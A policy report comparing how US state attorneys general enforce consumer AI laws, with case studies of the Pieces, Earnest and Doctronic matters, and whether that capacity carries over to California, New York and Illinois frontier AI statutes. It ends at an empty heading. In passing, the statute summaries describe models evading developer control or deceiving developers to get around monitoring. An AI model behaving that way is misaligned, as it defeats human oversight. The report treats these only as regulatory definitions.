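# Can State Enforcers of Consumer AI Laws Also Oversee Frontier AI Developers?

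## What do consumer AI laws and frontier AI laws ask a state to do?

US states regulate artificial intelligence through two kinds of law. Consumer AI laws protect individuals from discrimination, deception or unsafe products involving AI, such as software that screens out older job applicants or a chatbot that poses as a licensed therapist. Frontier AI laws cover the few companies that train the most powerful models, and they address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. States have long enforced consumer protection law, and several have spent the past few years extending it to AI. The country's first frontier AI law, California's, took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027.

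Each state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who sues companies on the public's behalf. In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general also brings the court cases under the frontier AI statutes, although other agencies collect most of the filings. The same office that pursues misleading advertisements and biased software would therefore have to prove that an AI company lied about a weapons test. How far the skills and powers used in one kind of case help in the other depends on what each kind of law requires.

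### Consumer AI law

Every state has a general statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. These statutes are the broadest consumer AI laws, though they don't mention AI, and many follow the federal statute that the Federal Trade Commission enforces. They cover what a company tells buyers, what it leaves out and, in most states, some conduct that harms consumers without deceiving them. A vendor who advertises untested software as "bias-free" faces much the same claim as a seller of fake diet pills. The attorney general can demand documents before suing, and can then ask a court to stop the practice, order refunds and impose a civil penalty. California's penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count one violation for each person the company misled.

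The AI-specific statutes add duties that apply before anyone complains. Colorado's 2024 AI Act went furthest. It would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to complete impact assessments, which describe an AI system's purpose, data, risks to people and safeguards. The start date was delayed from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and the legislature replaced the act in May 2026, before it applied. Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader, called the original act "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

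The replacement, SB 26-189, covers software that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, health care, schooling or essential government services, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies must instead provide notices, an explanation after a bad outcome, a right to correct the data, and human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A company that withholds these violates the statute, while biased results remain a matter for ordinary civil rights law. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts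 many of the industries likely to use such software. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first write rules for it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending suit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to incite self-harm or crime, unlawfully discriminate against a protected group, or produce child sexual abuse material. Unequal outcomes for a protected group do not by themselves prove intent to discriminate. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000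 for one it could not.

In Utah the main duty is disclosure. A business must answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks whether they are talking to a machine, and people in licensed occupations must disclose this without being asked in high-risk exchanges. A company that faces a deception claim cannot defend itself by blaming its chatbot. The state's consumer protection division can fine violators up to $2,500 per violation. The 2024 act that introduced these rules also set up an Office of AI Policy, which can sign regulatory mitigation agreements. These contracts relax a rule for one AI product for a limited time under supervision.

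Under a 2021 New York City law, an employer who screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before use, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates in advance. The city fines employers who skip these steps up to $1,500 per violation. The law does not limit how biased a tool may be, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds severe bias.

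### Frontier AI law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter frontier AI bill that the legislature passed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He called SB 53 a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and New York and Illinois copied it. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought it close to California's text (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three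 laws as sharing one regulatory template.

The thresholds are the same in all three. A frontier model is a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can pass the threshold by further training a smaller model. A large frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that these definitions exclude firms that only build products on someone else's model.

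Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If a chatbot harmed a thousand users one at a time, the case would not meet this definition and would fall under consumer law instead.

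The central duty is for large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a frontier framework, a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from their models. It must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds and safeguards, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law requires any specific test.

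Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Because companies may use a model extensively in-house before releasing it, large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

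Developers must report critical safety incidents as well, and the statutes define these narrowly:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

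Only the last of these can occur before someone is hurt or something is destroyed. Finally, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large frontier developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks.

The table shows where the states differ. It is based on the statutory texts, using the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for California, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) for New York, and the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for Illinois.

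| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident and audit reports also go to the attorney general |
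| Frontier framework | Large developers; yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, at or before release; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule that the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule that the agency agrees to |
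| Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Registration and fees | None | Large developers file a statement every two years and share the office's costs | Large developers file a statement every year and share the agency's costs |
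| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who sues for it | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |

The three acts let the attorney general seek the maximum penalties only from large frontier developers, though a smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must still publish a transparency report and report incidents. New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration statement. In the Illinois audit, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls a first for a US state AI law, an outside firm checks the company's compliance each year. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the state receives a redacted report. Federal action puts all of these laws at some risk. Davis Wright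 Tremaine reports that by April 2026 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider burdensome and had published a policy framework that calls for overriding them.

### Six tasks, two cases

A statute does little without enforcement capacity, meaning the legal powers, investigators, technical staff, reporting channels and money that let an agency enforce it. An agency uses that capacity for six tasks: learning of a problem, obtaining the evidence, reading technical material, judging whether safeguards are adequate, proving a violation, and securing a remedy. An office can be very good at some of these tasks and unable to do others, so it makes more sense to ask separately for each task whether consumer enforcement capacity transfers to frontier developers.

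Two invented cases, both before California's attorney general, show why. In one, a vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants and tells employers and applicants that it ignores age. In fact, the tool scores graduation year, which puts older applicants at the bottom of the ranking. In the other, a large frontier developer states in a transparency report that it ran every test its framework requires on whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the results fell below its threshold. In fact, the team was short of time and skipped the longest test.

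Thousands of applicants get rejections from the hiring tool, and some of them complain. A journalist can also test the tool by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in graduation year. Nobody outside the frontier developer can see that it skipped a test. Its report looks like any other, and there is no critical safety incident to report because nobody has been harmed. The quarterly summaries cover internal use and come from the same company. The attorney general would probably learn of the skipped test only from the developer's staff. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and it lets them use the state's whistleblower hotline.

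Once the office does know, it gathers evidence in a fairly similar way in both cases, demanding documents, then emails, then testimony. SB 53 helps a little by requiring a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. But the act gives the state no express right to inspect that information or to test the model, so the attorney general has to rely on the same general investigative powers used against the hiring vendor. The vendor's case also has more sources of evidence, because employers hold records of who applied and who advanced, and the state could buy a license and try the tool itself. In the frontier case, the defendant holds nearly all the evidence and will raise trade secrets and national security early and often.

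To check the hiring tool, an analyst needs to read a list of inputs and a spreadsheet of outcomes. If the tool advances 60 of every 100 applicants under 40 and 30 of every 100 older ones, the older group advances at half the rate of the younger group. The developer's files are harder to interpret. They contain test transcripts, scores, and notes on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools and repeated attempts. A model may score low because it cannot do the task or because the testers did not try very hard, and it takes someone with experience of such tests to tell which. An analyst might not need that experience in this case, because anyone can understand an engineer's message that reads "we skipped the long one," but would need it if the developer had run every test badly.

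SB 53 mostly spares the attorney general from judging whether safeguards are adequate. If the state wants to argue that the hiring tool is discriminatory as well as falsely advertised, it can draw on decades of employment cases about when the needs of a job justify a selection method that disadvantages one group. No comparable body of law exists for biological-weapons tests, and SB 53 does not create one. It does not require a model to meet any set safety standard. A developer violates the law by failing to publish or report what it requires, making false statements, or not following its own framework. The attorney general can therefore compare the developer's conduct with a document, much as the office compares a product with its advertisement.

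The office still has to consider adequacy, though, because the statement must be *materially* false and the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Skipping a redundant test is much less serious than skipping one that would have stopped the release, and the office cannot argue which of these happened without judging how much the test mattered. The agencies that receive the filings face this question more directly, because they may have to decide whether a thin risk summary is cause for alarm even when nobody has lied.

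The violation is easier to prove against the vendor than against the developer. Under California's consumer law, the state must show that the claim was likely to deceive people, but not that the vendor meant it to. Under SB 53, a statement is no violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The developer will argue that its scientists honestly thought the remaining tests were enough. But this defense covers only statements, not the separate violation of failing to comply with one's own framework, and a careful attorney general would plead both. The framework claim is weaker when the framework is vague, because a promise to "take appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to run a named test before release. This gives developers a reason to write vague promises.

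The remedies also differ. A court could order the vendor to stop making the claim and to refund the employers who bought the tool. If it counted one violation for each of 20,000 applicants, penalties could reach $50 million, although courts can award far less. The maximum penalty for the false safety statement is $1 million, or perhaps $2 million with the framework claim added. Even for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty sections of the three acts also do not provide for a court order to run the missing test or withdraw the model. Gluck lists injunctive relief among New York's remedies, but the text of the amended act provides only for monetary penalties. All three acts leave duties under other laws intact, so an attorney general who wanted such an order against a frontier developer would probably have to seek it under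 the general consumer statute, the same one that covers the hiring vendor's claim.

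## What can attorneys general and their technologists do in consumer AI cases?

So far, attorneys general have relied mainly on general consumer protection laws in their AI work. Few states had AI-specific laws in 2024, as Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) noted, and attorneys general planned to use consumer protection and privacy law. That April, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell issued an advisory warning that a company could violate the state's consumer protection act by misstating an AI system's reliability. A few months later, Texas settled with an AI company over an accuracy claim, and in 2025 Massachusetts settled with a lender over its scoring models. Because neither case went to trial, they are good evidence of what an office can investigate and negotiate, but much weaker evidence of what it could prove against a company that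 contested the case.

### From complaint to settlement

An investigation usually starts with something an outsider can see. A consumer files a complaint on the office's website, a reporter publishes a story, a former employee calls, or a staff lawyer reads an advertisement that seems too good to be true. The Texas case seems to have started with an advertisement. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, writes that the state opened it over advertised statistics that showed "an abnormally high efficacy rate."

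The lawyers then need documents, which they usually get through a civil investigative demand. This works like a subpoena but comes from the attorney general's office instead of a court. In Massachusetts, the attorney general may also take testimony under oath and examine documents "of whatever nature" that bear on a suspected violation, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Examination of books and records; attendance of persons; notice*. Texas's general consumer statute, in Justia's *Civil Investigative Demand* (2025), lets the consumer protection division send a demand to anyone who may hold relevant documents, including people it does not suspect of anything. In a case about medical software, the office could send demands to the hospitals that bought it. In a frontier case, it could send them to the outside firms that tested the model, and so rely slightly less on the developer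 for evidence.

Lawyers and paralegals read the material they receive for conduct that departs from the company's public claims or its own policies. If the case depends on numbers, an analyst recomputes them from the company's data. A contested case also needs an expert witness to explain the analysis to the judge and defend it under cross-examination. The expert is often a professor or consultant hired for that case alone.

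A company can fight the demand itself, which can take a long time. In February 2024 the Texas attorney general served a demand on PFLAG, a support organization for LGBTQ people and their families. The office suspected medical providers of disguising banned gender treatments for minors in their insurance bills, and it thought PFLAG might have relevant documents. PFLAG asked a trial court to set the demand aside. The office narrowed its requests the next month, but the dispute continued, and the Supreme Court of Texas heard argument in October 2025, 20 months after the demand. The court later sided with the attorney general in *Office of the Attorney General v. PFLAG, Inc*. It compared a demand to an ordinary request for documents in a lawsuit and wrote that courts are poorly suited to second-guess an elected officer's decision to investigate.

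That ruling helps the Texas office against any company that resists. Texas law also forbids the office to disclose what it collects unless enforcement requires it, which partly addresses developers' concerns about trade secrets. Still, a frontier developer could afford to litigate longer than a nonprofit. Even in a 20-month dispute, the developer might replace the model under investigation several times.

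When the office has enough evidence, it usually offers to settle. Texas can accept an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that takes effect once a court approves it and can require the company to repay people it harmed, according to Public.Law's *Voluntary Compliance*. Massachusetts calls its version an assurance of discontinuance. The company typically denies wrongdoing and gets a release from the state's claims, and the state gets promises it can enforce without first winning a trial.

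### What Texas can ask about an AI system

Texas's AI statute adds a second kind of demand designed for AI. The attorney general must run an online page for complaints under the statute, and any complaint there that alleges a violation allows the office to issue a demand. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out that a single complaint is enough, without reasonable suspicion. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) lists eight things the office may request:

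- a high-level description of the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits
- a description of the type of data used to program or train it
- a high-level description of the categories of data it takes in
- a high-level description of its outputs
- any metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance
- its known limitations
- a high-level description of monitoring after deployment and of user safeguards
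- any other relevant documentation reasonably necessary for the investigation

The table compares this with the general demand that PFLAG fought.

| | Demand under the AI statute | Demand under the general consumer statute |
|---|---|---|
| What allows it | A complaint on the attorney general's website | The office's belief that someone may hold documents relevant to a possible violation |
| Who may receive it | The person the complaint identifies | Anyone who may hold relevant documents |
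| What it covers | The eight items above | Any documents a party could obtain in a civil lawsuit, and sworn written statements |

The AI demand is easier to start than the general demand and, on its face, narrower. Four of its eight items require only a "high-level description," which the company writes in its own words. These descriptions would help a lawyer who doesn't know the product decide what to ask next, but they are unlikely to contain an admission. The metrics and known limitations are more useful, because a company whose private figures are worse than its advertised ones is exposed to a deception claim. The last item probably covers much of what the general demand could obtain from the company's own files, though a court could read "reasonably necessary" narrowly. The list does not include a right to run the system.

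The AI statute would be a poor tool against a frontier developer for other reasons. The attorney general cannot collect a penalty under it for a system that nobody has deployed, even after an accident. The statute also presumes that a company used reasonable care until the state shows otherwise, and it protects a company that finds its own violation through testing. For most purposes, a Texas lawyer investigating an AI company would do better with the older demand.

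### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies is a Dallas company whose software reads hospital records and drafts summaries of a patient's condition for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model generates. The company's website advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000, which is the same number.

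Refuting the claim would take far less work than confirming it. If the rate counts severe errors per summary, the 5.4 million summaries should contain fewer than 54 severe errors. To support the claim with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. But if the claim were true, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have only about a 1% chance of containing even one severe error, so a reviewer who found three would have strong evidence against the claim. That reviewer should be a clinician with access to the patients' charts, and the statistical analysis would be short. An attorney general's office could hire a clinician and a statistician by the day.

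It is unclear whether Texas did anything like this. The office said in its press release that its investigation found the metrics "likely inaccurate" and that they "may have deceived hospitals." It gave no error rate and did not explain how it reached this finding. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had accurately reported its hallucination rate. The company also complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said dealt only with that rate and not with safety.

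Pieces also said that the industry has no common scale for classifying hallucinations by risk, which would have mattered a lot at trial. A summary that gets a patient's age wrong by a year is a smaller error than one that leaves out an allergy, and Pieces had itself drawn the line between severe and minor errors. The state would have had to persuade a judge that this line was misleading before it could argue about how many severe errors there were.

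The settlement avoids that argument. Whenever Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, according to Law360. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the company may use an independent auditor instead. Pieces must also tell customers about harmful uses and misuses of its products that it knows or reasonably should know about. Rangel reports that the terms run through 2029 and that the state will monitor the company periodically. Pieces paid no penalty. It told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can rescind the agreement on request after one year.

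Texas therefore required Pieces to explain its rates but did not establish what those rates should have been. An attorney general could similarly press a frontier developer to explain the scores in its transparency report, which also contains results from tests the company designed and definitions it chose. Checking those scores would be much harder, because the attorney general would have nothing like patient charts to compare them with.

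### Earnest and the student loan scores

The Massachusetts case left a fuller record. Earnest Operations makes and refinances private student loans, and used a series of scoring models to decide who got a loan and at what rate. The Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the state's allegations in 41 numbered paragraphs. Earnest denies them.

The allegation closest to the usual idea of algorithmic bias concerns the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often borrowers from a given college default on their loans. Earnest's refinancing model was a scorecard, which added up an applicant's points on variables that staff had chosen and weighted. Until September 2017, the default rate of the applicant's college was one of those variables. The state alleged that it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalized in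 approvals and loan terms.

In an invented example, two applicants have the same income, savings and credit history, but one went to a college where 3% of borrowers default and the other to a college where 15% do. The second applicant loses ten points as a result. If Black and Hispanic applicants attended colleges of the second kind more often, they would pay more on average even though race was not an input to the model. To test this, an analyst can rescore past applications without the points for the college's default rate and see whose decision or interest rate changes. Lenders usually don't record the race of student loan applicants, so the analyst may have to estimate it from names and addresses. All of this is ordinary statistical work. The assurance does not give the size of the gap or describe the state's own calculation.

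The rest of the evidence is more like that of any consumer case. The state drew on several kinds of company records:

- Until 2018 underwriters could override the model. In internal chats, staff worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments and discussed individual underwriters' biases.
- Until June 2023 an automatic rule rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, before anyone looked at whether they could repay.
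- Staff who rejected an applicant by hand had to pick the reason from a drop-down menu. The menu left out some of the real reasons, so they chose another, and applicants received wrong explanations.
- Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups, and it built a later model in whole or in part to copy the earlier model's decisions.
- Company policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met its fair lending policy. The officer never received a single written certification.

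The last item bears directly on frontier AI law. Earnest wrote an internal safeguard, did not follow it, and had to answer to an attorney general. A claim that a large frontier developer ignored its own frontier framework has the same structure, and an office can prove it in the same way, by comparing the written policy with the missing records of compliance. Massachusetts did not need a theory of machine learning to do this, but it did need Earnest's policy to be specific enough to violate, and a vaguely worded frontier framework may not be.

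*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) credits two lawyers, a paralegal and an investigator, and names no technologist. The office may have had analytical help that it did not mention, but a small team with a competent analyst could have investigated everything it alleged. It helped that the technology was old and simple. A scorecard shows how many points each variable contributes, and a lawyer can follow it in an afternoon. A large language model has no such list, so an investigator can't find out why it gave an answer by removing one variable and adding up the score again.

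Massachusetts also had established rules to apply. Federal law bars lenders from discriminating and requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Some states have also specified how discrimination law applies to AI. New Jersey adopted rules under which a neutral practice that falls much harder on a protected group is unlawful unless it is necessary to a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest and no less discriminatory alternative exists, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). The rules name automated decision tools as a possible source of liability. A lawyer applying them to a model like Earnest's could use the company's data to check whether the model would have predicted defaults about as well without the college variable.

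Earnest paid $2.5 million and accepted extensive requirements for its operations. It must stop using a college's default rate and rank, and it must test its models for fair lending every year. It must also keep an inventory of every underwriting model that lists the training algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and test results. When it explains rejections to applicants, it must use methods to ensure that the models are interpretable. It must report to the state on an initial compliance review and then annually for three years, and it must hand over raw data about Massachusetts consumers on request.

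An attorney general could negotiate much the same list with a frontier developer, including annual testing, an inventory of internal models and access to data. A settlement could include kinds of orders that the frontier acts' penalty sections omit. But companies accept such terms when the alternative is worse, and SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation is less than what Earnest, a student lender, paid.

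### Proving what a chatbot does

Neither settlement required the state to prove how a large language model behaves in conversation. By November 2026, at least eight states had suits pending that may require such proof, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's suit concerns a cybersecurity incident. The other states say ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or harm others. They also say it pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. OpenAI answered in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

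The Associated Press does not name the states or the statutes they rely on, but the allegations fit the two standard consumer claims, deception and unfairness. A product may be deceptive if it imitates compassion or presents bad medical advice as sound, and unfair if it encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, even if nobody was misled. New York's legislature recently added unfair practices to its consumer law. According to Orrick's summary of the new definition, the state must prove a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs. A claim under Texas's AI statute would be harder to prove because that law requires intent.

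The Associated Press also does not say what evidence the states have of how the model behaves. They could use conversations that users and their families kept, demand OpenAI's logs and internal safety reviews, and have investigators pose as users and record the replies. Any of these can show that the chatbot once said something terrible, but showing how often it does so is harder. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and its behavior may change over a long conversation or with the next update. OpenAI can argue that a shocking transcript is a rare failure or came from a version the company has since replaced.

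To find out whether a chatbot gives consumers harmful replies, the state needs someone who can design a fair test. That person has to choose realistic opening messages, run each of them many times, decide in advance what counts as a harmful reply, and find out which version of the model a given user was talking to. The work resembles an undercover shopping test, which consumer offices know well, but it takes more statistics and some knowledge of how these systems vary. It is also the closest consumer enforcement comes to the testing behind a frontier developer's risk reports. But the chatbot investigator studies what the model does for ordinary users, and so gets no practice in elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities, which tests for catastrophic risk depend on. A state that becomes good at testing chatbots will still have learned useful habits, such as keeping careful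 logs and not relying on a single result.

### Who does the technical work

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues) reported in November 2025 that California Attorney General Rob Bonta had recently announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists." It gives no budget or number of posts, though the wording implies at least three hires. It is unclear whether Bonta has since filled the posts.

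Whoever takes these jobs will have many laws to cover besides SB 53. California now requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. It regulates companion chatbots, prohibits chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals, and is phasing in rules on labeling AI-generated images and audio. A technologist who spends the year on chatbot complaints, which arrive constantly and involve identifiable victims, will have little time to study a frontier developer's risk summary that nobody has complained about. Consumer work could give the office its first in-house AI experts but take up all their time.

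Other states have built teams around privacy. In June 2024 Texas set up a team in its Consumer Protection Division to enforce laws on personal data, biometrics and data brokers, along with the general consumer statute. Attorney General Ken Paxton called it the largest such team in the country, and Law360 infers from the Pieces agreement that the team's leaders worked on that case. New Hampshire and Virginia have also created privacy units. Law360 gives no headcount for any of the three and does not separate lawyers from technical staff, so Paxton's claim is little evidence that anyone on the team can test a model. Law360 also reports that tight budgets have led many attorneys general to leave privacy work to their existing consumer protection or computer crime divisions. The four people credited in the Earnest case are a better guide to how many work on a single investigation, and none of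 them had a technical title.

States make up for small teams by working together. They often investigate data breaches jointly through the National Association of Attorneys General, which spreads the cost of documents and experts across several offices. In November 2025 the Attorney General Alliance, another association of these offices, launched a bipartisan AI task force led by Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* describes its three roles as keeping attorneys general informed by bringing in experts, developing basic safeguards for the industry, and giving the states a standing forum to coordinate. Neither Kelley Drye nor Orrick mentions the task force having its own staff, investigators or budget.

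At the task force's first meeting, on January 14, 2026, the two chairs named deepfake pornography, chatbots' effects on children and large technology companies' responsibility for harmful content as priorities, according to Orrick. Catastrophic risk was not among them. The task force also partners with OpenAI and Microsoft, which may help attorneys general understand the products. But at least eight states are now suing OpenAI, and an office preparing to sue a company can hardly rely on it for technical training.

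States would also find it harder to work together under the frontier acts. When several states investigate a seller together, each can sue under its own consumer statute. The country has only three frontier acts, so at most three offices could share the cost of an expert on those claims. Other states could join only by bringing consumer claims.

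## What has Utah's Office of AI Policy learned to do?

Attorneys general mostly see an AI product after it has gone on sale and someone has complained. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also examines some products before launch, because their makers want the state to relax a rule first. The office agrees on safeguards with the company, reviews its data during a trial, and can end the trial. A state that wanted to supervise frontier developers closely would have to do similar things.

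### An office that cannot fine anyone

The office opened in July 2024 as part of Utah's Department of Commerce. The department's executive director appoints the office's director, currently Zach Boyd. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the office to run a program of research and trials, consult businesses about possible regulation, write rules for trial participants, and report to a legislative committee every November. The act does not give the office the power to fine or sue.

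Other parts of the department handle enforcement. The Division of Consumer Protection enforces the chatbot disclosure rules, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs complaints about deceptive businesses to it. Complaints about doctors and other licensed professionals go to the Division of Professional Licensing. The department's executive director, Margaret Woolley Busse, has also led Utah's fights with TikTok, Meta and Snap, according to KSL's *The trust factor*. Utah's AI specialists and consumer enforcers therefore answer to the same person, which should make it easy to pass on a problem.

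The Utah Office of AI Policy's website describes its work but doesn't give a headcount or budget. The office relies heavily on outsiders. In Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*, Boyd called it "shockingly easy" to gather advice, and the article notes that this saves the state the cost of hiring experts. But the office also shows signs of strain. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its Medical Licensing Board, the office asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

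The office's main tool is the regulatory mitigation agreement, which the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign. For a medical trial, that is the head of the Division of Professional Licensing. The office signed its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes an app that schools can offer teenagers to help them manage emotions and relationships (TechBuzz News, 2024). The company shares data with the state and discusses safety with it. A later agreement allowed Dentacor, a Utah company, to test an AI tool that helps diagnose dental conditions from X-rays (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

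### Doctronic's agreement, step by step

Doctronic runs an online health assistant and wanted its software to renew prescriptions without waiting for a doctor. Utah's licensing rules prevented this because only licensed people may authorize a prescription.

Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a company that wants relief sends the office a proposal, which the office may return for revision. The company then supplies a demonstration version of its product for the office to test and red-team (deliberately attack to find failures). If the product uses generative AI, the company also hands over the test cases from its own red-teaming. The office and the company then negotiate a contract.

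Doctronic and the state signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the service started in January 2026. The published contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), commits the licensing division not to enforce certain rules against the software or the doctors whose names appear on its renewals. The relief covers only renewals of drugs on an attached list, which has 192 drugs according to National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026). The software may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Injured patients can still sue.

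A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. It approves the renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines, and passes the case to a doctor if the answers conflict or suggest a complication. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

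The contract reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal afterward. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the software accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about, and must provide a random sample of cases. It must also report any adverse health outcome it learns of. If Doctronic breaks these terms, the office can demand more data and a plan to fix the problem, and the contract ends if the plan is inadequate. Either side can end the contract at any time for any reason.

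The contract treats agreement between the doctors and the software as a benchmark for the office to monitor, but it conspicuously sets no minimum.

### What the trial found

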